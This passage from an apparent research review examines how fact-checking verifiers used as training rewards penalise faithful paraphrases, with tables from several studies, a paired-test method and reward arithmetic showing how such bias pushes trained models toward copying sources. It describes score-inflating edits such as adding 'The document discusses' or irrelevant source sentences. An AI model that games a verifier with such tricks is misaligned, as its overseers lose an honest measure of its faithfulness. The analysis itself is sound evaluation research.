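Ramprasad and Wallace describe gains of 0.10 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, as comparable to the effect of a factual correction. SummaC-Conv and UniEval respond more to the harmless edits than to the corrections, which suggests they may be unreliable for comparing summaries.

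A higher score after adding a source sentence is not necessarily an error. If two of a summary's four sentences are supported, adding a fifth copied from the source raises the supported share from 50% to 60%, so a method that reports this share should give a higher score. Ramprasad and Wallace think the score should not rise, because the addition corrects nothing, but this is partly a disagreement about what the score should measure. Either way, a developer who uses the score as a reward would be rewarding the copying of irrelevant sentences.

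They also found that adding words that carry no information can raise a score. In an example they picked for effect, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to an unsupported claim that water has "structural memory". When they added the fragment "The document discusses", the score rose to 0.49. The GPT-4 judge usually lowered its score when they added phrases like this.

Another of their experiments shows why rewording is necessary. They trained a small neural network to predict each method's scores from superficial features, such as the two-word sequences a summary shares with its source and the proportion of new words. The predictions correlated moderately to strongly with the real scores, and most weakly for UniEval and the GPT-4 judge. The methods may rely on wording, but these correlations don't prove it. Similar features also predicted the human labels about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval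 did, so the scores of a method that judged only meaning would correlate with these features too.

The edits avoid this problem, but every summary that GPT-4 reworded already contained an error. If a paraphrase lowers the score of an unsupported summary, the score has moved in the right direction, and no false negative has occurred. The experiment shows that harmless rewording changes the scores, but not how often it causes a verifier to reject something true.

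### Rewording summaries of long documents

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) came closer to that by starting from summaries meant to be accurate. The summaries came from SQuALITY (science fiction stories), LexAbSumm (judgments of the European Court of Human Rights) and ScholarQABench (answers based on several computer science papers). GPT-4o made seven edits to each summary, most of them the same as Ramprasad and Wallace's, with a more concise version in place of the shuffled one.

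The table shows average scores for the original legal summaries and four of the edits. SummaC-ZS is a simpler version of SummaC-Conv, and BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source.

| Method | Original | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Equivalent negations | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
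| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Paraphrasing lowers AlignScore's score by about a quarter, SummaC-Conv's by more than a third and BARTScore's by nearly half. The scores of the other three do not fall, so not all verifiers share AlignScore's weakness, at least with this kind of rewording.

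Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is the most interesting case because developers use it as a training reward. Paraphrasing hardly changes its average score on any of the three datasets (0.84 to 0.85 on the legal summaries, 0.56 to 0.56 on the stories and 0.32 to 0.32 on the science answers). The story scores had plenty of room to fall, since the negations lowered their average from 0.56 to 0.30. The model gave story summaries only 0.11 to 0.19 in a separate experiment, where Mujahid and colleagues varied how much text surrounded each retrieved source sentence. Its scores were probably higher in the rewording experiment because it received the whole story.

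The same suspicion is more reasonable for AlignScore. Paraphrasing barely lowers its results on the stories (0.18 to 0.16) or the science answers (0.21 to 0.20), but both start so low that they have little room to fall.

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B may still be sensitive to wording, because an average can stay the same while individual verdicts change. If one sentence in ten fell from 0.9 to 0.4 and another one in ten rose from 0.4 to 0.9, a fifth of the verdicts would change at a threshold of 0.5, and the average would not move. The summaries also already restate long documents in new words, so paraphrasing them may not take the text any further from the source. The legal summaries may be an exception. Their BARTScore is 0.16, compared with 0.03 for the other two datasets. BARTScore tends to favour text that follows the source, so this suggests that the legal summaries stay closer to the original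 wording, which would explain why paraphrasing does the most harm there.

Mujahid and colleagues acknowledge that no one checked whether the original summaries were fully supported or whether GPT-4o's edits preserved their meaning. This matters most for the negations, where the scores from UniEval and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B fall by around half. Double negatives are easy to get wrong, and a verifier is right to reject a rewrite that accidentally reverses a fact. But Ramprasad and Wallace spot-checked their own rewrites and still saw scores from MiniCheck, UniEval and the GPT-4 judge fall after negations. The verifiers probably do have a weakness here, though it may be smaller than the averages suggest. It is also fairly unimportant for ordinary writing, since few people would state a simple fact as a double negative.

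### Certified false negatives

In mathematics, we can be certain that a rewritten answer keeps its meaning. Developers who train models on mathematical problems use programs, also called verifiers, to compare the model's answer with a known correct one. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four of these programs by changing the form of correct answers in ways that cannot change their value. For example, if the correct answer is 1/3, then 12/36 and 1/3 followed by a full stop are also correct. If a verifier rejects either, we know it is wrong without asking a human judge. Xin calls such a rejection a certified false negative.

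The four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. The same software library accepted 53.8% with one group of settings and 79.9% with another. Under its default settings, changes to spacing and punctuation that no reader would care about caused 93% of the wrong rejections.

The method can also prove that a verifier accepts wrong answers. If a change is sure to make an answer wrong, any acceptance is a false positive. One verifier accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000. The same verifier accepted only 87.3% of the equivalent answers, but it never rejected one. In the remaining cases it crashed or returned no verdict, which requires a different fix from a wrong rejection.

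A definition settles whether two fractions are equal, but nothing similar settles whether "laid off" means the same as "sacked". In some contexts it does, and in others laid-off employees can expect to return. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, decided against automatic synonym replacement for this reason when they built tests for verifiers. They found that swapping a word for its synonym can introduce a factual error or leave the correct label unclear.

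Some changes to sentences are almost as safe as changes to fractions. A program can write "one" for "1", change the format of a date or move "in 1953" to the front of a sentence. But these edits leave most of the words where they were. The guarantee that the meaning stays the same weakens as rewrites get further from the source, and verifiers are most likely to go wrong on distant paraphrases. For those, people have to judge whether the meaning has changed.

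### How to run a paired test

None of these studies has all the parts of a sound test, but together they suggest how to put one together.

1. Collect claims that people agree the source supports. Prefer claims whose evidence is in one place and needs no inference, so that neither missing text nor difficult reasoning can cause a rejection.
2. Write several versions of each claim at increasing distance from the source, without adding or dropping any information. Measure the overlap with the source itself, since a rewrite can differ from the original claim without moving further from the source.
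3. Have several people compare every version with the source before anyone sees the verifier's verdicts. Drop the versions they disagree about, and report how many that was at each distance.
4. Make a false version of each one by changing the same fact at every distance, and have people check those as well.
5. Run the verifier on everything with the same source text and the same threshold. Count failures to answer separately. If the verifier's verdicts vary from run to run, repeat the test on identical claims to see how often they change by chance.
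6. For each pair, record whether the verdict changed and in which direction.

Here is one possible set of claims for the invented source sentence "The firm sacked half of its employees after profits fell for three years in a row".

| Distance | ROUGE-2 precision of supported version | Supported version | Matched false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 0.93 | The firm sacked half of its employees after profits fell three years in a row. | The firm sacked a third of its employees after profits fell three years in a row. |
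| Light rewording | 0.69 | The firm dismissed half of its employees after profits fell for three straight years. | The firm dismissed a third of its employees after profits fell for three straight years. |
| Distant paraphrase | 0.06 | The company dismissed one in two of its staff following a third consecutive annual drop in profits. | The company dismissed one in three of its staff following a third consecutive annual drop in profits. |

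Suppose we have 200 such sets and compare the verdicts on the supported near-copies with those on the supported distant paraphrases. All the numbers are invented.

| | Distant paraphrase accepted | Distant paraphrase rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy accepted | 150 | 36 | 186 |
| Near-copy rejected | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The verifier accepts 186 near-copies (93%) and 156 distant paraphrases (78%), so its true positive rate falls by 15 points. The verdict changes in 42 pairs. In 36 of them (18% of all pairs) the verifier accepts the near-copy and rejects the paraphrase, and in six (3%) it does the reverse. If rewording only added noise, we would expect about as many changes in each direction, and a split as uneven as 36 to six would occur only about three times in a million.

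Counting changes in both directions prevents two mistakes. Reporting only the 36 changes in one direction would exaggerate the effect, since some verdicts near the threshold will change with any rewording. Reporting only the difference in averages would miss that a verifier is erratic if it isn't also biased (for example, if it made 40 changes each way).

The human checkers will also miss some paraphrases that the source no longer supports. Suppose they missed ten of the distant paraphrases, and the verifier correctly rejected all ten. At least 26 of the 36 rejections would still be wrong, compared with six changes in the other direction.

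Results on the false versions show what kind of fault the verifier has. For example, it might accept 60 of the 200 false near-copies (30%) and 30 of the 200 false distant paraphrases (15%).

| | Supported claims accepted | False claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 93% | 30% | 81.5% |
| Distant paraphrase | 78% | 15% | 81.5% |

Balanced accuracy is identical for near-copies and distant paraphrases, so it doesn't show that the verifier accepts fewer claims, true or false, as the wording moves away from the source. The verifier might still be good at ranking true paraphrases above false ones. If it had also accepted 30% of the false distant paraphrases, balanced accuracy would have fallen to 74%, and the problem would be that it was worse at telling true claims from false ones in distant wording. In either case, it rejects 22% of a policy's faithful paraphrases,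 compared with 7% of its near-copies.

### Why binning and rewording give different answers

The existing results conflict most clearly on Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Godbole and Jia found that it rejects 6% of the supported claims in a dataset of mostly copied summaries and 28% in a dataset of heavily paraphrased ones. But when Mujahid and colleagues paraphrased summaries, the model's average score did not change. Results for prompted judges conflict in a similar way. GPT-4-turbo's rejection rate rises steeply from the first dataset to the second, but Ramprasad and Wallace found that their GPT-4 judge was fairly stable under every change except negation.

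I think both sets of results are probably right but measure different things. Sorting claims by overlap also picks up the effects of harder inference and wrong labels, whereas rewording a claim leaves the inference unchanged. If a paired test on the same claims found a fall of only five points, wording would account for five points of the 22-point gap between the two datasets, and other causes would account for the remaining 17.

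But the rewording studies cover a much smaller range of wording than the binned studies, which run from near-copies to claims that share almost no phrases with their source. GPT-4o's paraphrases start from summaries that are already reworded, and nobody measured how much their wording differs from that of the documents. A verifier could give two free paraphrases the same score and still score a copy higher than either. A score averaged over whole summaries is also a less sensitive measure than a count of wrong rejections.

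Chen and colleagues tested six older verifiers on a wider range of rewording, from sentences copied from news articles to sentences from the articles' reference summaries, which reword the articles heavily. They treated both kinds as supported. They also made false versions by replacing a verb or adjective with its opposite. All the claims in each set have the same label, so the accuracy figures convert directly into acceptance rates, which the table gives in percent. The three MNLI models are NLI models, FactCC and DAE are verifiers trained on automatically generated examples, and FEQA compares answers to questions.

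| Verifier | Source sentences | Source sentences with a word reversed | Reference summaries | Reference summaries with a word reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-RoBERTa | 92.9 | 87.6 | 52.1 | 47.8 |
| FEQA | 81.0 | 72.2 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| FactCC | 72.5 | 65.1 | 40.6 | 36.8 |
| MNLI-ELECTRA | 79.7 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| MNLI-BERT | 76.5 | 71.5 | 77.1 | 60.2 |
| DAE | 67.0 | 65.2 | 77.7 | 74.6 |

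MNLI-RoBERTa's acceptance rate drops by about 40 points when the claims come from summaries instead of the article, but by only about five when one word makes the claim false. FEQA and FactCC show a similar pattern. For these three, acceptance depends far more on where the sentence comes from than on whether it is true. The other three show little sign of penalizing rewording, and DAE accepts a higher share of the summaries than of the source sentences.

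These are still different claims, not rewrites of the same one. A reference summary can combine facts from several places, and it may include a detail the article lacks, which the verifier is right to reject. So the 40 points reflect other causes as well as wording, as the binned results do. The false versions are evidence that the change doesn't come simply from the verifier finding more errors, because MNLI-RoBERTa rejects true and false claims at nearly the same rate among the summaries.

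The verifiers also differ widely from one another. MNLI-BERT accepts as many summaries as source sentences here, although Rajaee and colleagues' BERT, also trained on MNLI, rejected nearly half of the entailed pairs with the least overlap. The two experiments used different test sentences, and Chen and colleagues left out the training pairs in which the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. We can't assume that a verifier has or lacks the bias just because a similar model does.

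If GPT-4o kept the meaning, the drop in AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores on paraphrased legal summaries is fairly direct evidence that wording alone lowers them. For Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the 22-point difference between datasets probably overstates the effect of wording, and the lack of any change after GPT-4o's paraphrases probably understates it. I suspect the penalty is small for light rewording and larger for distant paraphrase. The GPT-4 judges are old, so their results are a poor guide to the judges developers use in 2026, which may well be more consistent.

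## Where the bias comes from

A verifier might reject paraphrases because of what it learned before verification training, because of the examples or rewards in that training, or because of how users feed it documents. Researchers have tested some of these explanations on small entailment models, but for prompted judges they are still mostly conjecture.

### Training data in which shared words predict the answer

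In NLI datasets, shared words are a useful cue for entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The hypothesis was entailed in 2,158 of these pairs and not entailed in 261, so a model that always answered "entailed" for them would be right 89% of the time. The exceptions do little to correct this bias, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), and a model can handle those with a second shortcut.

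McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but just half are entailed. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". A BERT model trained on MNLI got nearly all the entailed pairs right and did far worse than chance on most of the others.

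Newer datasets contain the same cue, and low overlap also helps predict the label. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, entailed pairs share the most words and neutral pairs the fewest. Before filtering, guessing the label from overlap alone was right 57% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three labels. In the hardest filtered version, it was right 40% of the time. The collection method also matters. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tried two new methods, one using sentence similarity and one using translation, and overlap predicted the label much more strongly with them than with the usual method.

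### Testing the model before and after training

To see whether the bias predates NLI training, Rajaee and colleagues used a method from *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021). BERT learns to fill in missing words in pretraining, so it can attempt NLI with no further training. Rajaee and colleagues put a blank between the two sentences, as in "A couple sits in the grass? ___, people are outside", and checked whether BERT preferred "yes", "maybe" or "no".

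They then trained the model on small numbers of NLI pairs. In a second set of runs, they balanced these pairs, drawing them evenly from four levels of word overlap for each label. The table gives accuracy on HANS in percent.

| Training pairs per label | Ordinary, entailed | Ordinary, not entailed | Balanced, entailed | Balanced, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.5 | 53.1 | – | – |
| 16 | 73.2 | 34.4 | 95.6 | 9.3 |
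| 32 | 98.3 | 3.3 | 82.2 | 21.5 |
| 64 | 99.4 | 1.1 | 69.8 | 35.1 |
| 128 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 7.7 |
| 256 | 98.1 | 3.3 | 84.9 | 17.5 |
| 512 | 100 | 0.1 | 86.8 | 15.8 |

The untrained model barely favors either answer. After training on 32 ordinary pairs per label, it labels almost everything in HANS as entailed. Balancing usually reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and the results vary a lot from run to run. It also lowers accuracy on MNLI itself, from 61.4% to 53.2% with 512 pairs per label.

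Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning. But their BERT model scored only 42% on MNLI before fine-tuning, so it may have shown no bias then because it could hardly do the task. Utama and colleagues' results are more convincing because they used a larger model, RoBERTa-large. Before fine-tuning, it scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. After fine-tuning on 512 pairs per label, it scored 84.3% on MNLI but only 54.8% on HANS, so it had lost some of its ability to avoid the traps in HANS.

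A bigger gap in the evidence is that HANS contains only full-overlap pairs. Rajaee and colleagues never scored the untrained or lightly trained models on entailed pairs with little overlap, so they tested the origin of the familiar bias but only inferred the origin of the reverse one. The inference is reasonable, since both cues are in the same training data. Running the same models on the seven overlap bins the researchers had already made would show whether it is correct.

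Training data could lead a model to reject a paraphrase even when it partly captures the meaning. Suppose only one in nine low-overlap training pairs is entailed, which gives odds of 1 to 8, and a new claim's meaning favors support by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 8, or a 33% chance of support, so the model rejects the claim. That is the right answer for pairs like those in training. But in the human-labelled RAGTruth responses that Pham and colleagues examined, about 88% of the sentences that the language models wrote in their own words had no error. That gives odds of about 7 to 1, and the same evidence from meaning would raise the chance of support to 97%. A verifier could therefore have learned its training data well and still reject too much of the text it checks. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the one-in-nine figure is invented.

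### Debiasing methods that fix only one side

Rajaee and colleagues also tested three methods that other researchers had developed to make NLI models rely less on shortcuts.

- Long tuning trains the model for 20 passes through MNLI instead of three.
- The forgettable-examples method first trains a very simple model that ignores word order. It collects the roughly 66,000 pairs that this model never learns, or learns once and then forgets, and gives the main model extra training on them.
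- Product of experts trains the main model alongside a weak one that picks up superficial cues. It multiplies their probabilities during training, so the main model gains little from pairs that the weak model already gets right and has to learn from the rest.

| Method | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5 | 29.3 | 98.5 | 48.2 |
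| Long tuning | 99.0 | 32.6 | 97.8 | 48.2 |
| Forgettable examples | 91.8 | 55.9 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Product of experts | 71.6 | 62.2 | 79.3 | 71.4 |

These are again accuracies on HANS. Long tuning helps little, while the other two methods make the models much better at recognizing high-overlap pairs that are not entailed. However, when Rajaee and colleagues sorted SNLI pairs by overlap, they found that models trained with any of the three methods still rejected low-overlap entailed pairs about as often as before.

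Part of the improvement on HANS comes from predicting "not entailed" more often. With product of experts, BERT gains 33 points on the pairs that are not entailed and loses 27 on those that are. This helps a model that accepts too much. A model that wrongly rejects paraphrases needs to predict "entailed" more often, and it also has to recognize that different words can mean the same thing.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish between a feature's probability of sufficiency and its probability of necessity for a label. For a feature such as word overlap, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example that lacks it would produce the label. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing it from an example that has it would change the label. HANS tests whether a model treats overlap as sufficient for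 entailment, while rejecting paraphrases suggests that the model treats overlap as necessary. A model can stop inferring entailment from shared words and still infer non-entailment from different words.

Joshi and colleagues argue that word overlap is close to necessary for entailment. Replacing a random word in "The actor paid the doctor" might give "The teacher paid the doctor" or "The actor liked the doctor", and the original sentence supports neither. The label stays the same only in the rare case that the new word is a synonym. This is true of random changes, but someone who paraphrases a source chooses replacements that keep its meaning. A model that has learned how random changes usually affect the label will misjudge these paraphrases.

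*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measures reliance on overlap using only high-overlap pairs, so the improvement it reports may not extend to low-overlap paraphrase. HANS results may also overstate how often models wrongly accept high-overlap pairs. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but 93.6% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap. HANS uses constructions, such as the passive voice, that are rare among such pairs in MNLI.

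### A reward that makes wrong rejections cheaper

The bias may also come from the reward used in training, not just the data. Yuan and colleagues trained their verifier, SEVA, partly by reinforcement learning. SEVA rejected "reduce emissions" as a paraphrase of "lowering greenhouse gas output", and they blame the reward for this. It classified the supposed error as scope inflation and proposed replacing "emissions" with the source's phrase, "greenhouse gas output".

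The human label makes sense because "emissions" in a sentence about a policy like this one usually means greenhouse gases, and support depends on how an ordinary reader would understand the claim. SEVA's objection has some merit, since emissions can include soot. But SEVA wasn't consistently strict, because it accepted "implemented" as a match for "enacted", although governments often enact a regulation well before they implement it.

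Yuan and colleagues say that SEVA gets more reward signal for naming an error type than for labeling a claim supported. When the correct verdict is "unsupported", one part of the reward gives 0.6 for naming any of six error types and 0.4 for suggesting a fix of at least ten characters. When the correct verdict is "supported", that part gives 1.0 for naming no error, but still gives 0.3 for wrongly naming one.

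We can calculate how strong this incentive is from the published formula. The next table adds up the parts of the reward that depend on the correct verdict, for a SEVA answer with a stated confidence of 0.5. It assumes that a rejection includes an error type and a fix.

| SEVA's verdict | Claim is supported | Claim is unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.375 | −0.050 |
| Reject | −0.005 | 0.375 |

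Correct acceptances and correct rejections earn the same reward, but a wrong rejection loses slightly less reward than a wrong acceptance. To maximize its reward, SEVA should therefore accept a claim only if the chance that it is supported exceeds about 53%, instead of 50%. This difference looks too small to explain much on its own. However, the calculation leaves out the partial credit that SEVA can receive while learning to fill in the error fields, and that credit may have strengthened the effect.

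The error rates also suggest that the reward played a limited role. SEVA wrongly rejected 31.8% of supported claims before reinforcement learning and 35.9% afterwards, so most of the problem was already there. This comparison is rough because 28% of the earlier model's outputs were not in a readable format. Wrong acceptances fell from 38.5% to 25.4% after the training. Yuan and colleagues suggest balancing the reward between the two labels but did not try it, so their diagnosis remains a hypothesis.

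Some of Yuan and colleagues' other training data could plausibly teach the same habit. For later versions of the verifier, they generated extra examples by using six strategies to change supported claims into unsupported ones. One strategy is called "paraphrase", but their example changes "CEO announced merger" to "CEO denied merger". None of the six produces a reworded claim that is still true. A model trained on many such examples could learn that a changed word means an error, although they didn't test for this.

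### Evidence lost when documents are split

Some wrong rejections may instead come from splitting long documents into chunks. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B with and without 500-token chunks, and splitting lowered its share of "attributable" verdicts by an average of 6 percentage points on documents longer than 500 words.

Splitting lowers the true positive rate much more on some datasets than on others. On WiCE, the rate for these long documents fell from 84.4% to 63.3%, while on ClaimVerify, which contains answers from AI search engines, it fell only from 90.3% to 89.9%. Splitting also made the verifier reject more unsupported claims, because it accepted fewer claims overall, whether supported or not.

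Chunking doesn't explain the gap between copied and paraphrased summaries, because it makes the gap smaller. It raises the verifier's rate of wrong rejections from 6.0% to 11.8% on AggreFact-CNN and from 28.4% to 30.5% on AggreFact-XSum.

The best way to tell lost evidence from a wording failure is to change what the verifier reads and keep the claim the same. If the verifier rejects a claim when it reads chunks but accepts it when it reads the whole document, splitting the document probably caused the rejection. If the document is too long for the verifier, a person can pick out the relevant passages and supply them together. If the verifier still rejects the claim, it has a problem with the wording or the reasoning.

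Godbole and Jia also propose R2-diff, a check that takes less compute. R2-diff is the claim's ROUGE-2 precision against the whole document minus its highest ROUGE-2 precision against any single chunk. When R2-diff was above zero, splitting the document changed more than 10% of verdicts to "unattributable" on eight of 11 datasets. Changes in the opposite direction stayed below 5%.

R2-diff can miss the claims that matter most here. Suppose one chunk says "The firm was founded in 1990" and another contains the sentence about sacking half of its employees. The claim "The firm was founded in 1990 and sacked half of its employees" has an R2-diff of 9/11 − 5/11 = 0.36, which correctly shows that it needs both chunks. "The company dates from 1990 and dismissed one in two of its staff" also needs both, but the only two-word sequence it shares with the document is "of its", so its R2-diff is 1/12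 − 1/12 = 0. A value of zero is good evidence that a near-copy hasn't lost its support, but weak evidence that a distant paraphrase hasn't.

### Prompted judges

The experimental results on BERT and RoBERTa don't transfer easily to a general language model prompted to act as a judge. Such a model's training is much more varied, and its developer rarely discloses whether that training included NLI data.

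Some of these models show a similar tendency. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5.1 sets of 3,000 MNLI pairs, with equal numbers of the three labels in each set. They report that it leans towards "neutral" when word overlap is below 0.2, and they give detailed figures for BERTScore, a related measure that uses a language model to rate how similar two texts are. Among the least similar pairs, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" only 24.7% of the time, although a third of the pairs were entailed, so it must have rejected at least a quarter of the entailed ones. Among the most similar pairs it answered "entailment" too often (40.7%), so general strictness doesn't explain the result. But the dissimilar pairs may need more inference or have worse labels, and Sun and colleagues did not test where the tendency comes from.

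Other evidence has the same limitation. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to do worse on inference pairs with less overlap, but also on longer sentences. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) describes a judge that marked down interpretations because they were "not explicitly stated", even when people thought they were accurate. Those interpretations included feelings or causes inferred from what someone had said, so they went beyond paraphrase.

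*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) comes closest to testing the causes in larger models, though it studies word frequency rather than word overlap. It compares language models before and after fine-tuning on NLI data, and finds that the training makes them rely more on how common the words are. This supports the idea that NLI data teaches shortcuts to large models as well as small ones. The finding also complicates rewording tests, since replacing a word usually changes its frequency along with the overlap.

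The judge's prompt may also contribute to the bias. A judge told to label a sentence unfaithful "when in doubt", like the one in *Averaging Bias*, may be following that instruction when it rejects unfamiliar wording. A developer could easily test this by running the same supported claims with and without the instruction, phrasing each claim once close to the source's wording and once far from it. If the gap in acceptance rates between the two phrasings shrank without the instruction, the prompt would be part of the cause. If both rates rose equally, the instruction would only be making the judge stricter in general.

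## How a wording-dependent error changes what training rewards

When a verifier rejects a faithful paraphrase, the effect on training depends on whether the policy can learn to avoid the rejection. Most of the theory comes from work on math problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. The theory also applies to source support if "right" means "supported by the source".

### Random errors weaken the signal

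Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, however the answers are written. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the expected difference between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive this factor in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* and test it with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. At those rates, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. Right answers still receive more reward on average whenever a + b is less than 1, so the training signal is weaker but points in the same direction.

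The factor equals twice the verifier's balanced accuracy, minus one. So if errors were random, balanced accuracy would be a sensible basis for choosing a training reward.

The evidence from training mostly agrees, with exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a run in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the factor was still 0.4. In one set of coding experiments, false positives also did more harm than false negatives, even when the factor was the same. Slower learning can also lower the final score if training stops after a fixed number of steps.

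### When the rejection depends on the wording

If the verifier rejects 1% of supported sentences that copy the source and 20% of those that reword it, a copied sentence receives an average reward of 0.99, while an equally true reworded sentence receives 0.80. Training treats this difference like any other difference in reward, so it favors copying. More samples won't remove the error, because the average rewards differ.

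A false near-copy of the source can outrank a faithful paraphrase if the error is large enough that the verifier accepts false near-copies more often than true paraphrases. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B came close to this in Godbole and Jia's tests, where it accepted about 72% of true claims in the heavily paraphrased dataset and 70% of false claims in the mostly copied dataset.

Cai and colleagues show that the simple theory fails when the verifier's errors depend on style. The training update then gains an extra term, the covariance among equally correct answers between the verdict and the direction in which each answer pushes the policy. If the verifier accepts copied answers more often than equally correct paraphrases, this term pushes the policy toward copying.

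In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) reach a similar result for models that agree with their users too readily. A behavior becomes more common in training if it covaries positively with reward in the starting model's answers. For copying in one-sentence answers, this covariance is p(1 − p) × (s_c − s_a), where p is the starting chance of copying, and s_c and s_a are the verifier's acceptance rates for copied and authored sentences. The initial training pressure to copy is therefore weak if the model almost never copies and strongest if it copies half the time.

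There is still little theory about this kind of error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer, to focus on cases where it accepts a wrong one. According to Gupta and Joshi, the largest theoretical gap in the field is errors that depend on the response and that a policy can exploit.

### What copying adds to the reward

Pham and colleagues write the faithfulness reward, R, in terms of copying. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, these add ρ × s_c to the reward, and the authored ones add (1 − ρ) × s_a. Adding the two and rearranging gives

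R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The reward rises linearly with the fraction of sentences the policy copies, and the slope is the support gap, s_c − s_a. In an answer of n sentences, replacing an authored sentence with a copied one raises the reward by (s_c − s_a)/n on average.

This is true by arithmetic, but it assumes the two acceptance rates stay fixed. A policy can do better by copying selectively, because replacing a rejected sentence with an accepted copy adds 1/n, while replacing an already accepted sentence adds nothing.

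As expected, Pham and colleagues found that before any training, a model's answers to the same question scored higher when they copied more. This held for every model and question collection they sampled. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers was enough to raise the copy share.

### Real safety and verifier error

The support gap arises because copied sentences are more likely to be supported by the source, and the verifier may also judge them more leniently. We can separate these effects by splitting each acceptance rate, as before, into supported and unsupported sentences that the verifier accepts.

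All the figures in this example are invented. The last column shows the results for a repaired verifier that accepts true paraphrases as readily as true copies.

| | Copied | Authored | Authored, verifier repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share truly supported | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True positive rate | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| False positive rate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
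| Gap from copied | – | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The repair removes 0.17 of the 0.24 gap. Of the remaining 0.07, a little over 0.06 comes from copied sentences being safer and less than 0.01 from the verifier's leniency toward false ones. The exact split depends on the order in which the differences are removed, but false negatives account for most of the gap in any order.

False positives matter so little here because only 2% of copied sentences are unsupported. A one-point difference in false positive rates applies only to that 2%, while a one-point difference in true positive rates applies to the 90% of authored sentences that are supported. A developer who worries only about false claims getting through could easily overlook the difference in true positive rates, which has the larger influence on the policy's style.

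The policy can close only part of the gap by making fewer mistakes in its own sentences. A perfect verifier would still produce a gap of 0.08, because 98% of copied sentences and 90% of authored ones are supported, and the policy could close that gap by improving. But even if every sentence of both kinds were supported, the original verifier's false negatives would leave a gap of 0.19, because it would accept 99% of the copies and 80% of the paraphrases.

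Rejections also become less reliable as the policy becomes more accurate. In the example, the verifier rejects 26% of authored sentences, 18% wrongly and 8% rightly, so about 69% of its rejections are mistakes. If the policy improved until 99% of its authored sentences were supported, about 96% of the rejections would be mistakes, and training on them would mostly teach the policy to avoid true sentences that the verifier rejects.

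### How far the policy moves

Developers often limit how far training can move the policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently the policy and the starting model spread their probability over possible answers. If training could find the best possible policy under this penalty, it would be

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

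Here π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and π*(y) is the best policy's. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The best policy's odds of one answer over another equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β).

Suppose every answer is a single sentence, the starting model copies 25% of the time (odds of 1 to 3), and β is 0.1. Suppose also, for now, that each style's reward is its average acceptance rate. The original verifier's gap of 0.24 multiplies the odds of copying by exp(2.4), or about 11, and copying rises to 79%. With the repaired verifier, the odds only double, and copying rises to 40%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

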